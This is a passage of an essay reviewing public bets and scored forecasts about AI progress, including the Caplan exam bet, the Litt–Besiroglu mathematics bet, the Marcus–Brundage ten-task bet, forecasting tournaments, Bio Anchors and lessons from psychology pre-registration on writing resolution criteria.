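They would have lost the 2026 bet anyway. By the deadline, models had saturated the MATH benchmark and AI had won gold at the Olympiad. About three years after the offer, a reader reviewed the list and found that only the dishwasher and Tesla thresholds had not been met.

Losing did not force Barnett to expect AGI soon. From the beginning, he had said that he saw a large gap between good benchmark scores and AI's effect on the economy, and that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. The distinction is fair because he drew it before he lost. He did move his median for AI that radically transforms human life, from about 2070 to 2047.

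Another reader had offered to take the 2030 bet if both sides agreed to cancel it should the major companies deliberately slow down. Someone then asked whether OpenAI had triggered this exception by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and the reader who had proposed the exception couldn't say.

### Bryan Caplan's exams

By then Barnett had also bet on the opposite side. The economist Bryan Caplan had given ChatGPT one of his labour economics exams, and it got a D. In *AI Bet!*, Caplan argued that at least 95% of new technologies greatly overpromise, and that enthusiasm for AI looked like mass hysteria. In January 2023 the two men bet $500 at even odds, with Barnett paying in advance.

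By 30 January 2029, Caplan must give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI that Barnett chooses. It gets one attempt at each, and Caplan marks the answers as he would a student's. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five.

Two months after the bet began, OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan gave it 73 out of 100 on the same exam, the fourth-highest mark in the class. He had expected a C that year, a B within three years, and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. He wrote that "base rates have clearly failed me".

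Caplan's first explanation was that GPT-4 had seen his blog post, which contained the exam and his answers. Friends told him that the training data was too old to include the post. He then tried an exam from an entirely new course, for which no earlier papers existed. He reports in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that GPT-4 came top of the class with 74 out of 90. This was the right way to check for a leak, and he accepted the result even though it went against him.

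Caplan didn't concede the bet. He gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck, which is about right if an AI has a 90% chance of an A on each exam, because it would then miss the target of five As out of six 11% of the time. Barnett was also cautious in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. He had marked the exam himself and also given it an A, but not by a large margin, and he wasn't sure that GPT-4 could win the bet. Caplan is entitled to wait until 2029, and doing so isn't stubborn, because he had already said publicly that he was wrong about the technology.

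Requiring his six most recent exams was a good choice. By the deadline, most of them will have been written after the bet began, so memorizing the exams on his blog won't be enough for a model to meet the bet's terms.

The bet's weakness is that Caplan marks the exams himself, with his own money at stake. He took five points off GPT-4's answer about universal basic income because it hadn't explained that the policy was misguided or that the point of an experiment would be to convince its supporters of this. One reader complained that he was penalizing the model for disagreeing with his politics. Barnett can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, but Tabarrok can only replace an exam with the next most recent one, not change the mark. So far the problem is theoretical, since Caplan has given GPT-4 two As.

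### Daniel Litt and the Annals

Besiroglu changed sides as well. In March 2025, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, mocked predictions that AI would soon do everything better than people, including smelling flowers. He thought AI was probably a couple of decades away from producing high-quality mathematical research, while Besiroglu thought it would happen sooner.

Besiroglu and Litt bet on whether AI could write number theory papers by 2030 as good as those in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, Besiroglu risked $250 and Litt risked $750, so Besiroglu needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even on average.

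Besiroglu (2025) set out the conditions for a prediction market in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*. The AI would have to work autonomously, with no detailed mathematical guidance, and spend no more than $100,000 on computing per paper. Litt would be the judge.

Traders soon noticed that the terms didn't say whether one paper was enough or the AI had to be able to produce such papers repeatedly. Besiroglu replied with an answer from ChatGPT. Litt said he understood the bet to be about a repeatable ability, but that an AI that autonomously proved something like the Riemann hypothesis should be enough. He also explained that the bet stood in for the harder-to-judge question of whether the best models would be better than top mathematicians at research. The $100,000 was a rough guess at what it costs a top mathematician to produce such a paper.

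He also wasn't sure who should win if a model could write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not in others. He hoped it wouldn't come to that, and promised to favour Besiroglu if the outcome was unclear. One trader expected this situation, reasoning that some parts of mathematics are like chess and others aren't. The trader put the chance that AI would be competitive with mathematicians at over 70%, and the chance that it would dominate them at under 35%.

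By February 2026 Litt expected to lose the bet. In an essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had misjudged what both existing and future models could do. On 1 August OpenAI announced ten new results in mathematics from its Astra model, and Litt conceded within days, 17 months into the five-year bet. He said that AI had not yet met the terms but would very soon.

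Litt explained that he had imagined a system able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. A person who can produce one usually has a broad set of skills, including choosing good questions and building theories. Litt thought the models still lacked many of these skills, but had so much knowledge and surpassed people so far in other respects that they could get excellent results anyway. Their best work covered only a small part of what mathematicians do.

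That answer would have given him a respectable excuse for not paying. The bet was meant to show whether AI had overtaken top mathematicians, and he didn't think it had. In *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), an interview published a month after he conceded, he still argued that solving problems is only one part of mathematics. His February essay even described the standard as the best few papers of 2025, which sounds higher than an ordinary *Annals* paper. But he had lost, or was about to lose, under the wording he had accepted, and he kept his doubts about the larger question separate.

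Several results since May 2026 come close to meeting the terms, and each raises a different problem. In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Scientific Capabilities* (2026), the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would recommend the proof to the *Annals* without hesitation. Litt's interview treats the solution as autonomous. But the conjecture is in geometry, and the bet was about number theory.

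As Aaronson mentions, AI has proved that the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function are never more than 3/8 from the line where the Riemann hypothesis puts them. Since the nineteenth century, mathematicians had been able to show only that the distance was slightly less than 1/2, so the quality of the result is hardly in doubt. Whether it would win the bet depends on how much guidance the AI received and how much the computing cost.

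The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November fits Litt's own example of a single achievement that would suffice, except that Levent Alpöge guided the work. The proof also came without an ordinary paper, and an attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, quotes Alpöge calling that version an "unreadable travesty of slop". No journal could publish a proof that long, but it would be strange to say AI had fallen short of the *Annals* for that reason.

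On a strict reading, it isn't clear that any single result has met every condition, and the repeatability condition requires more than one result. But Litt promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases, so Besiroglu would probably win the bet anyway. Litt's concession looks early by a few months at most.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

The largest bet is still open. Marcus and Brundage published its terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* on 30 December 2024. If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

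At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning. The 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charities. The odds are therefore weaker evidence of Brundage's confidence than in an ordinary bet. They are even weaker evidence of Marcus's confidence, and he added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs from them.

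A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. It has broad discretion, can consult anyone and can take months. The judges must determine whether a task is technically possible at a modest cost, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has built a system for it. One system doesn't have to do everything, but ten completely separate ones wouldn't count.

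In September 2026, when Jensen Huang declared that AGI had arrived, Marcus said AI had completed "approximately zero" of these tasks. That is hard to reconcile with AI's record on two of them.

One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. Astra did something very similar with the games of ARC-AGI-3, though a strict judge could object that those games are small and simple compared with commercial ones. The task only has to be feasible within the budget, and Astra's result makes that look likely.

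The other task is to translate mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. The original wording said "arbitrary" proofs. After Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who designed the task, a note replaced that wording with a test on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The papers can rely only on results that are already in formal libraries, or that the system can reach by reading a limited number of extra pages, with the limit still "TBA". The AI must succeed on all 20, so one that succeeds on 95% of such papers has only a 36% chance of passing. The recent computer-checked proofs suggest that AI has most of the required ability, but they don't show that it is reliable enough.

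The coding task requires more than 10,000 lines of "bug-free" code, written reliably from a description or in conversation with a non-expert. The difficulty is now the "bug-free" requirement rather than the length, because testing can reveal bugs in ordinary software but can't show that there are none. The judges will therefore have to decide which faults matter.

Four other tasks have a similar problem. An AI must follow a new film, answer questions about a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries, and write persuasive legal briefs. The obituaries must not contain obvious inventions, and the briefs must not cite invented cases. A later amendment says that the biographies and obituaries should match the length and quality of those in the *New York Times*. The terms don't specify a number of films or briefs, or a permitted error rate, so an AI that invented one case in a thousand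 briefs could be judged to have either succeeded or failed.

The remaining three tasks are to write Pulitzer-quality books, to write Oscar-quality screenplays, and to make "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries", all with little or no human involvement. Brundage needs eight tasks and there are only seven others, so he can't win without at least one of these. In a discussion on Astral Codex Ten, someone made this point to Marcus and added that presumably everyone agreed AI hadn't done any of them yet. When the bet was announced, one reader had told Marcus that these three were close to superintelligence and that he had probably got a good deal.

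The bet may therefore depend on how the panel treats mathematics. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but judges could reasonably decide that a great proof is a scientific discovery of Nobel quality. They would then have to decide whether it was also paradigm-shifting, and whether a human had contributed too much, as Alpöge probably did. A generous panel could already credit Brundage with seven tasks and be debating the eighth, while a strict one could credit him with none, as Marcus does.

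The two men still have more than a year to narrow the gap between those readings by publishing the missing numbers. Agreeing on those numbers would be harder in December 2027, because each man would then know which ones he needed to win.

### Who conceded, and who judged

The five bets differed widely in who decided the outcome and in how confident the person betting on AI needed to be. The percentage in the table is the probability of winning at which that person would expect to break even.

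| Bet | Confidence needed | Who decides | Planned length | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander against Vitor | 50% | Gwern, if they disagreed | 3 years | Alexander won at the deadline |
| Tomás B. and Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu | 50% and 75% | Mostly published scores | Nearly 4 and nearly 8 years | Barnett conceded after 11 months, Besiroglu after 20 |
| Barnett against Caplan | 50% | Caplan, with an appeal | 6 years | Open, with Barnett well ahead in 2023 |
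| Besiroglu against Litt | 25% | Litt | 5 years | Litt conceded after 17 months |
| Brundage against Marcus | 91% | An agreed panel | 3 years | Open |

Surprisingly, the judges with money at stake have been fair. Caplan gave GPT-4 top marks, and Litt conceded before he had to. Both had made their reasoning public, and colleagues would soon have criticized a mathematician who called an excellent paper mediocre to save $750. That protection is weaker when quality is a matter of taste, as with screenplays. Chen had no stake in Alexander's bet and ruled against him twice, though he expected AI to win by 2025.

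Wagers settled by published scores required less judgment, but their terms could be precise and still measure the wrong thing. Barnett and Besiroglu specified how to count MMLU subjects and adjust computing costs for inflation, but Barnett hadn't looked at the MATH problems. Although Litt's standard was far vaguer, he understood the subject well enough to recognize what was happening before any paper reached a journal.

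Barnett, Besiroglu and Litt had all bet against rapid progress, and all three conceded before the deadline. This is to their credit, but it doesn't show that long-timeline forecasters are more willing to concede. People who put money on written terms are probably more willing than most to admit a mistake, and none of the people who bet on AI has yet been in a position to concede. Alexander came closest, when he withdrew his early claim after Chen's ruling. Brundage's bet is the only one that the person betting on AI could still easily lose. None of the bets was about the date of AGI itself, so someone who lost could still reasonably think it was far away.

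## What scored forecasts show about each side's errors

The wagers involved only a few people, all confident enough to risk money. Tournaments and surveys collect numerical forecasts from hundreds of people, including many who had taken no side in public. Most of these forecasts were too low, especially for mathematics and revenue. But some groups were much further off than others, and how well forecasters appear to have done in any period depends partly on who chose the questions.

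### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, explains that participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons, and could win prizes for good ones. They stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

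The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
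| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off on all four results. If the results were independent, together they would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. They aren't independent, so the true ratio is smaller, but it still clearly favours the experts.

The Olympiad result involved some luck. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), the AI systems solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold, and none of the five was harder than problems AI could already solve. The sixth was far beyond anything AI had managed. If the exam had included one more hard problem, the same systems would probably have missed gold, and the 2.3% forecast would have seemed reasonable. But a forecaster in 2022 should have allowed for the chance of an easy exam, and 2.3%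 was very low given that chance.

The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions, including those on climate technology and weapons. The superforecasters did better than the experts on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50, and it actually cost $7.50. If the superforecasters generally expect technology to change slowly, that would explain both this success and their failure on AI.

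Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple formulas, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. Many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events, which suits such formulas.

The largest error may have been in forecasts of training costs. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reported in 2023 that both experts and superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only about $100 million to $180 million. A reader of that post noticed that the experts had started with a much higher estimate and lowered it after talking to the superforecasters, so being persuaded seems to have made their forecast worse.

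Differences in assumed growth compound into large differences in projected spending. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* shows that the superforecasters put current spending at $35 million and expected it to grow by 6% to 11% a year, whereas Epoch AI used 34% to 91%. After eight years, $35 million becomes about $80 million at 11% annual growth, about $360 million at 34%, and more than $6 billion at 91%.

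We can learn little from this about the long-range forecasts for "advanced AI", where the superforecasters' median was 2060 and the AI experts' was 2046. The organisers found almost no correlation between accuracy on short-range questions and beliefs about long-range risks. The long-range numbers were also unstable. In the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2050. In a survey shortly afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070. The definitions differed, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

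### Learning from a miss

Some forecasters had already badly underestimated progress on the same benchmarks. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from superforecasters on the site Hypermind. They expected the best MATH score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. They expected the best MMLU score to be 57%, and it was 68%. Steinhardt's own expectations for MATH had been even lower, according to Planned Obsolescence.

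Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. He also checked whether he had been right for the right reasons. He had thought MATH scores could easily rise by 14 points, and they rose by 18. He had named most of the causes but had forgotten that larger models are usually trained on more data.

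This explanation of the error is much more useful than "progress surprised everyone" because it identifies something to include in the next forecast. Steinhardt also cautioned that the experts in the tournament may have beaten the superforecasters on MATH partly because they knew about Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% around when the first forecasts were due.

### One-year forecasts for 2025

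At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the coming year. Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people answered between 30 November and 20 January. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, so the group mostly had short timelines. Epoch AI published the results a year later.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome | Actual change as a share of forecast change |
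|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
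| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The starting values for the first three benchmarks include o3, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. This makes the FrontierMath forecast a little less impressive than it looks. Anyone who answered before 20 December started from 2%, while later respondents already knew that a model had reached about 25%.

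Even so, these forecasts were much better than those of 2022, and some were too high while others were too low. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those who expected them later. The later group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. That group was hardly sceptical, though, since 90% of all respondents expected such machines by 2040.

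Some respondents guessed too low on Cybench because they thought companies would avoid publishing high scores that made their models look dangerous. People guessed too high on SWE-bench Verified because companies were training hard for the test and reasoning models suited it. Epoch AI's reviewer still found those reasons convincing, suspected that chance might explain the miss, and advised forecasters as a group not to change their minds much. That seems lenient, since scores improved on o3's by only 56% as much as they had forecast. Readers would have been suspicious if a long-timeline forecaster had dismissed an underestimate of that size as chance.

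The error in the revenue forecast has a better explanation, because we can calculate how much of the error it accounts for. The organisers gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they assumed revenue would double or triple. Tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, which closes only about a fifth of the gap between forecast and outcome. The rest of the error arose because revenue grew nearly fivefold, faster than these respondents had assumed.

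### Todd's review of 18 months

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared forecasts from the previous year and a half with events. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that AI experts had underestimated it less, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic.

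Many of the forecasts came from a panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Todd joined in August and predicted a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He expected faster progress than most of the panel did. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, but AI had already scored 53% by the end of 2025.

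The 32% is surprisingly low compared with the AI Digest survey. The survey's median respondent had expected scores to reach 40% a full year sooner, and made that forecast more than six months before Todd made his. Unless the two questions counted scores differently, a self-selected group of mostly junior AI professionals forecast more accurately than a panel of experts and a well-informed writer.

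Todd gave two reasons for his errors. He did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a result halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that going from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

The second reason holds up well for FrontierMath. At 2%, a model gets one problem right for every 49 it gets wrong. At 40.7%, it gets about 34 right for every 49 wrong, so the odds of solving a problem rose about 34-fold in the 13 months to the end of 2025. At the same pace, the score would be about 95% by the end of 2026. Progress therefore had to speed up only modestly to reach the startling 94% in September. Todd couldn't have done this calculation in August 2025, because it uses the score from the end of that year.

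Revenue again exceeded most of the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected annual revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for all the leading companies by the end of the year may have been too high. He correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

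The biggest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in about 2054. These are seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. AI solved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

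The researchers' forecasts had not been getting more accurate, either. In the previous survey, they had predicted such a solution in 27 years, or around 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was much closer, at December 2035, although their question was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. That date was still about nine years too late for the mathematics, though not necessarily for the publication.

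### Reading six months as eighteen

Todd suggested a rule of thumb that anything company leaders promised in six months would take between six and 18 months, and said that anyone who had assumed this would have done "pretty well".

In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it (Daring Fireball, *Claim Chowder*, 2026). Tripling the six months would put the first deadline at September 2026.

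Whether he met it depends on whose code counts. Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI continues to make rapid progress* called the forecast definitively false for all code in 2025, estimating that AI wrote about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code people actually used. The 40% share would have had to more than double in about a year for the forecast to come true by even the extended deadline. The forecast did much better inside Anthropic. Infobae reported in October 2026 that, according to the company's securities filing, Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September, the last month Todd's rule allows.

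Redwood Research's earlier check, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, warned that Amodei had an incentive to imply that his prediction had come true. It also noted that people often misquote his 12-month forecast by dropping the "may". Daring Fireball saved the prediction for a year, hoping to laugh at it, but then judged it only somewhat wrong.

The rule allows too much time for longer forecasts. Tripling the 20 months in Musk's April 2024 forecast extends his deadline to April 2029, and the same rule extends Anthropic's deadline for "powerful AI" from early 2027 to about 2031. Neither extended deadline has arrived as of 2026, so the rule can't yet show that either forecast was good.

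A factor of three is also a larger error than "only a little." By Todd's own comparison, events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, so they have taken about 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as in the scenario.

### Why two lists of the same predictions disagree

*2025 in AI predictions* covers much of the same period and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Of the 12 predictions about 2025 that it grades, nine overestimated AI, one underestimated its progress, one was partly right, and one was correct. The correct one was Marcus's forecast that no system would complete more than four of the tasks in his bet with Brundage.

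Both reviews can be accurate because they draw on different groups of forecasters. The list collects striking predictions about the near future, and its author acknowledges that people who make such predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI. Todd's review relies mainly on panels, where everyone answers the same question, including people who would never have posted a prediction.

Deadlines also bias the lists. Suppose 100 people forecast when AI will reach some milestone, with dates spread evenly from 2026 to 2035, and it arrives at the end of 2030. As a group, they were about right. But a reviewer in early 2028 would find that all 20 forecasts for 2026 and 2027 were too early. Forecasts that are too late can't fail until the milestone arrives, so the reviewer would wrongly conclude that everyone had expected too much.

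A reviewer who starts from what AI has already achieved makes the opposite mistake. In 2016 and 2022, the researcher Katja Grace asked AI experts when AI would reach 32 milestones. Alexander checked their answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* in 2023. Six milestones had come earlier than the 2016 forecasts predicted, and six were late. Nine had come earlier than the 2022 forecasts predicted, and none were late, which he took as a sign that the experts had become much worse at forecasting.

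But the count of nine early milestones and no late ones exaggerates the experts' error, because the earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so nothing could have been late in 2023. The stronger evidence that their forecasts were too late is that they had given eight of the nine early milestones less than a 10% chance of coming so soon. With 32 milestones, well-judged forecasts should have produced about three such surprises at most.

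Alexander also found a likely reason, which is that many experts seem to have partly chosen a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of a date. Over the six years between surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. An expert who answered "about six years away" in both 2016 and 2022 could have been right the first time and badly wrong the second. The researchers who put a Millennium problem 27 years away in one survey and about 30 years away in the next may have been doing the same thing.

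Which side the errors appear to support also depends on what is measured. An analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power, the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A short-timeline forecaster could accurately cite the benchmark results, while a long-timeline forecaster could accurately cite the others.

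Counting only hits and misses hides how far off people were. One forecaster on the 2025 list gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium problem that year. That didn't happen, but AI solved one of the problems less than nine months after the deadline, while the researchers' median forecast was about 28 years too late. Another forecaster predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best score then was 37.2%, but Claude Fable 5.2 came within a point of the target in November 2026. Both forecasters should be marked wrong, but they had a better idea of what was coming than many people who weren't on any list.

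### Intervals that were too narrow

Forecasters can also err by being too confident. In November 2024 the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini published a questionnaire that asked people for ranges instead of single numbers. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) observed that people struggle to remember what they thought was impossible a few years ago, or what they thought would be easy but still hasn't happened. Many of the people he spoke to had very confident opinions, and he thought they would have been equally confident five years earlier.

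Asking for a range makes this kind of error measurable. If a forecaster gives 90% intervals for 20 quantities, about 18 of the outcomes should fall inside them. If only 12 do, the forecaster was overconfident, even if the misses are evenly split between too high and too low.

People expecting slow progress have often seen results fall outside their forecast ranges. In Steinhardt's first contest, the result on the MATH benchmark was far outside what the superforecasters thought plausible. He believes most inexperienced forecasters don't realise how wide a 95% interval has to be. In two of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell outside his interval because he had expected too little progress.

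The other side has given fewer intervals to check, but it has made many predictions with certainty. In 2025 one forecaster saw "zero chance" that the world would not have AGI, meaning AI capable of doing all jobs, by the end of 2026. That deadline is now less than a month away. Musk said in the same year that if digital superintelligence did not arrive in 2025, it would arrive in 2026 "for sure".

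A wide interval can still be informative. Besiroglu's median for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was too low, but the outcome of 40.7% fell well within his 80% range of 14% to 60%. His forecast would have prepared planners for that result, unlike the forecast that gave Olympiad gold a 2.3% chance.

### The faulty number in Bio Anchors

Bio Anchors, a model Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, is the failed forecast whose error has been explained most precisely. Cotra estimated how much computation training a transformative AI would take, using several guesses based on biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then estimated when developers could afford that much. Her central date was in the 2050s, which now looks much too late.

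Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses a 2025 report card by John Crox to identify where the Bio Anchors model went wrong. The model depends on "effective compute", which grows when developers buy more computing power or when better algorithms let them do more with it. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a later version, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold each year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and the price of computing, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year when the actual rate was about 200%.

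With their figures, computing power alone would have grown about 2.8-fold a year, since 2.8 × 1.3 is about 3.6. Replacing only the 1.3 for algorithms with the corrected 3.0 gives total growth of about 8.3-fold a year, so algorithms account for roughly three-quarters of the error on a logarithmic scale. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020, it would take about 22 years to get there at the expected rate, 13 with the algorithms corrected, and 12 at the actual rate. The full model is more complicated than this calculation.

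Cotra had taken the figure mainly from a paper on an old image-recognition task, where the computation needed for a given performance had halved about every 16 months, an improvement of about 68% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow problem with a clear score. Later research suggested that progress is instead slower on easy tasks, where people have already found most of the improvements, and faster at the frontier.

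Cotra and her critics had already noted this weakness. Cotra wrote in the original report that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model, and the pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist had pointed out that the evidence was thin. Marius Hobbhahn had argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values instead of ranges for quantities like this one. The model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical estimate.

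The superforecasters' caution also made a large difference in the same model. Using some of their forecasts as inputs, the tournament's organisers got a median date for transformative AI of about 2080, while Cotra's own estimate by then was 2040.

Crox's corrected version of Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030. Astral Codex Ten remarks that this matches the current mood, which is a reason for some caution, since people tend to stop looking for errors once a model produces the answer they expect. But the correction can be tested. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year and AGI still hasn't arrived well into the 2030s, algorithmic progress can't explain the error again, and the guesses about how much computation AGI needs will be the obvious thing to recheck.

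## How to write resolution criteria that hold

Scientists can move the goalposts too. A psychologist who expects an effect can collect data, try several analyses and report the one that shows it as if that had been the plan. Pre-registering the plan should prevent this, and enough psychologists now do it that researchers have been able to measure the difference it makes.

The difference is largest for registered reports, where a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the result. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. People who write registered reports may test riskier ideas, which could explain part of the gap, but 96% still seems too high to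 come from accurate predictions alone.

Posting a plan that nobody reviews seems to achieve much less. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, describe a comparison between psychologists who only posted plans to a public registry and others who posted none. About 68% of findings were positive in both groups.

Wiseman and Watt then examined a stricter registry, which Watt helped set up at Edinburgh University for experiments on psychic powers. Its administrators review each plan for an experiment meant to confirm a hypothesis, and have asked for changes to almost all of them. Researchers can't alter or withdraw a plan once testing starts. Only 16% of the hypotheses on this registry succeeded, against 46.6% in unregistered experiments from the same journals. This field is useful to check because, if psychic powers don't exist, sound experiments using the usual 5% threshold should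 succeed about 5% of the time, and the registered experiments came much closer to that. Researchers chose whether to register, though, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the gap.

Researchers also depart from their plans, often without saying so. *Comparing dream to reality* (Claesen, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) checked 27 preregistered studies from a leading psychology journal. Two followed their plans fully, and one disclosed all its changes. The other 24 had at least one change that the researchers had not fully disclosed, most often to the statistical analysis or the rules for excluding data. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023), which covers mostly medical research, estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had main outcomes that differed from the registered ones, though this includes changes that the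 researchers disclosed.

Some changes to a research plan are harmless. One team planned to test 80 children, recruited 81 by mistake and reported it. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compares 459 registrations with the papers that followed: more than half of the studies dropped a hypothesis and more than half added one, but there wasn't enough evidence to say that the added ones were more likely to succeed. People can depart from a plan without favoring the answer they want, but readers can't tell whether they did unless someone compares the plan with the paper. Most AI forecasts get neither that comparison nor a review beforehand, since forecasters publish them in posts they can edit later.

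### Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the Bio Anchors model, published unusually specific forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Some were for published numbers, such as METR's time horizon at a 50% success rate, for which her median was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would be under 15. She also chose an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, and gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20% chance of doing each harder one. She scored all ten task forecasts in August (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

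| Field | Easier task (80%) | Her verdict in August | Harder task (20%) | Her verdict in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play *Pokémon* as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Win at *Slay the Spire 2* as often as a top player | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far from done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
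| Designing games | Make a visual novel as good as the worst on sale | Probably done | Make one clearly better than a game she admires | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

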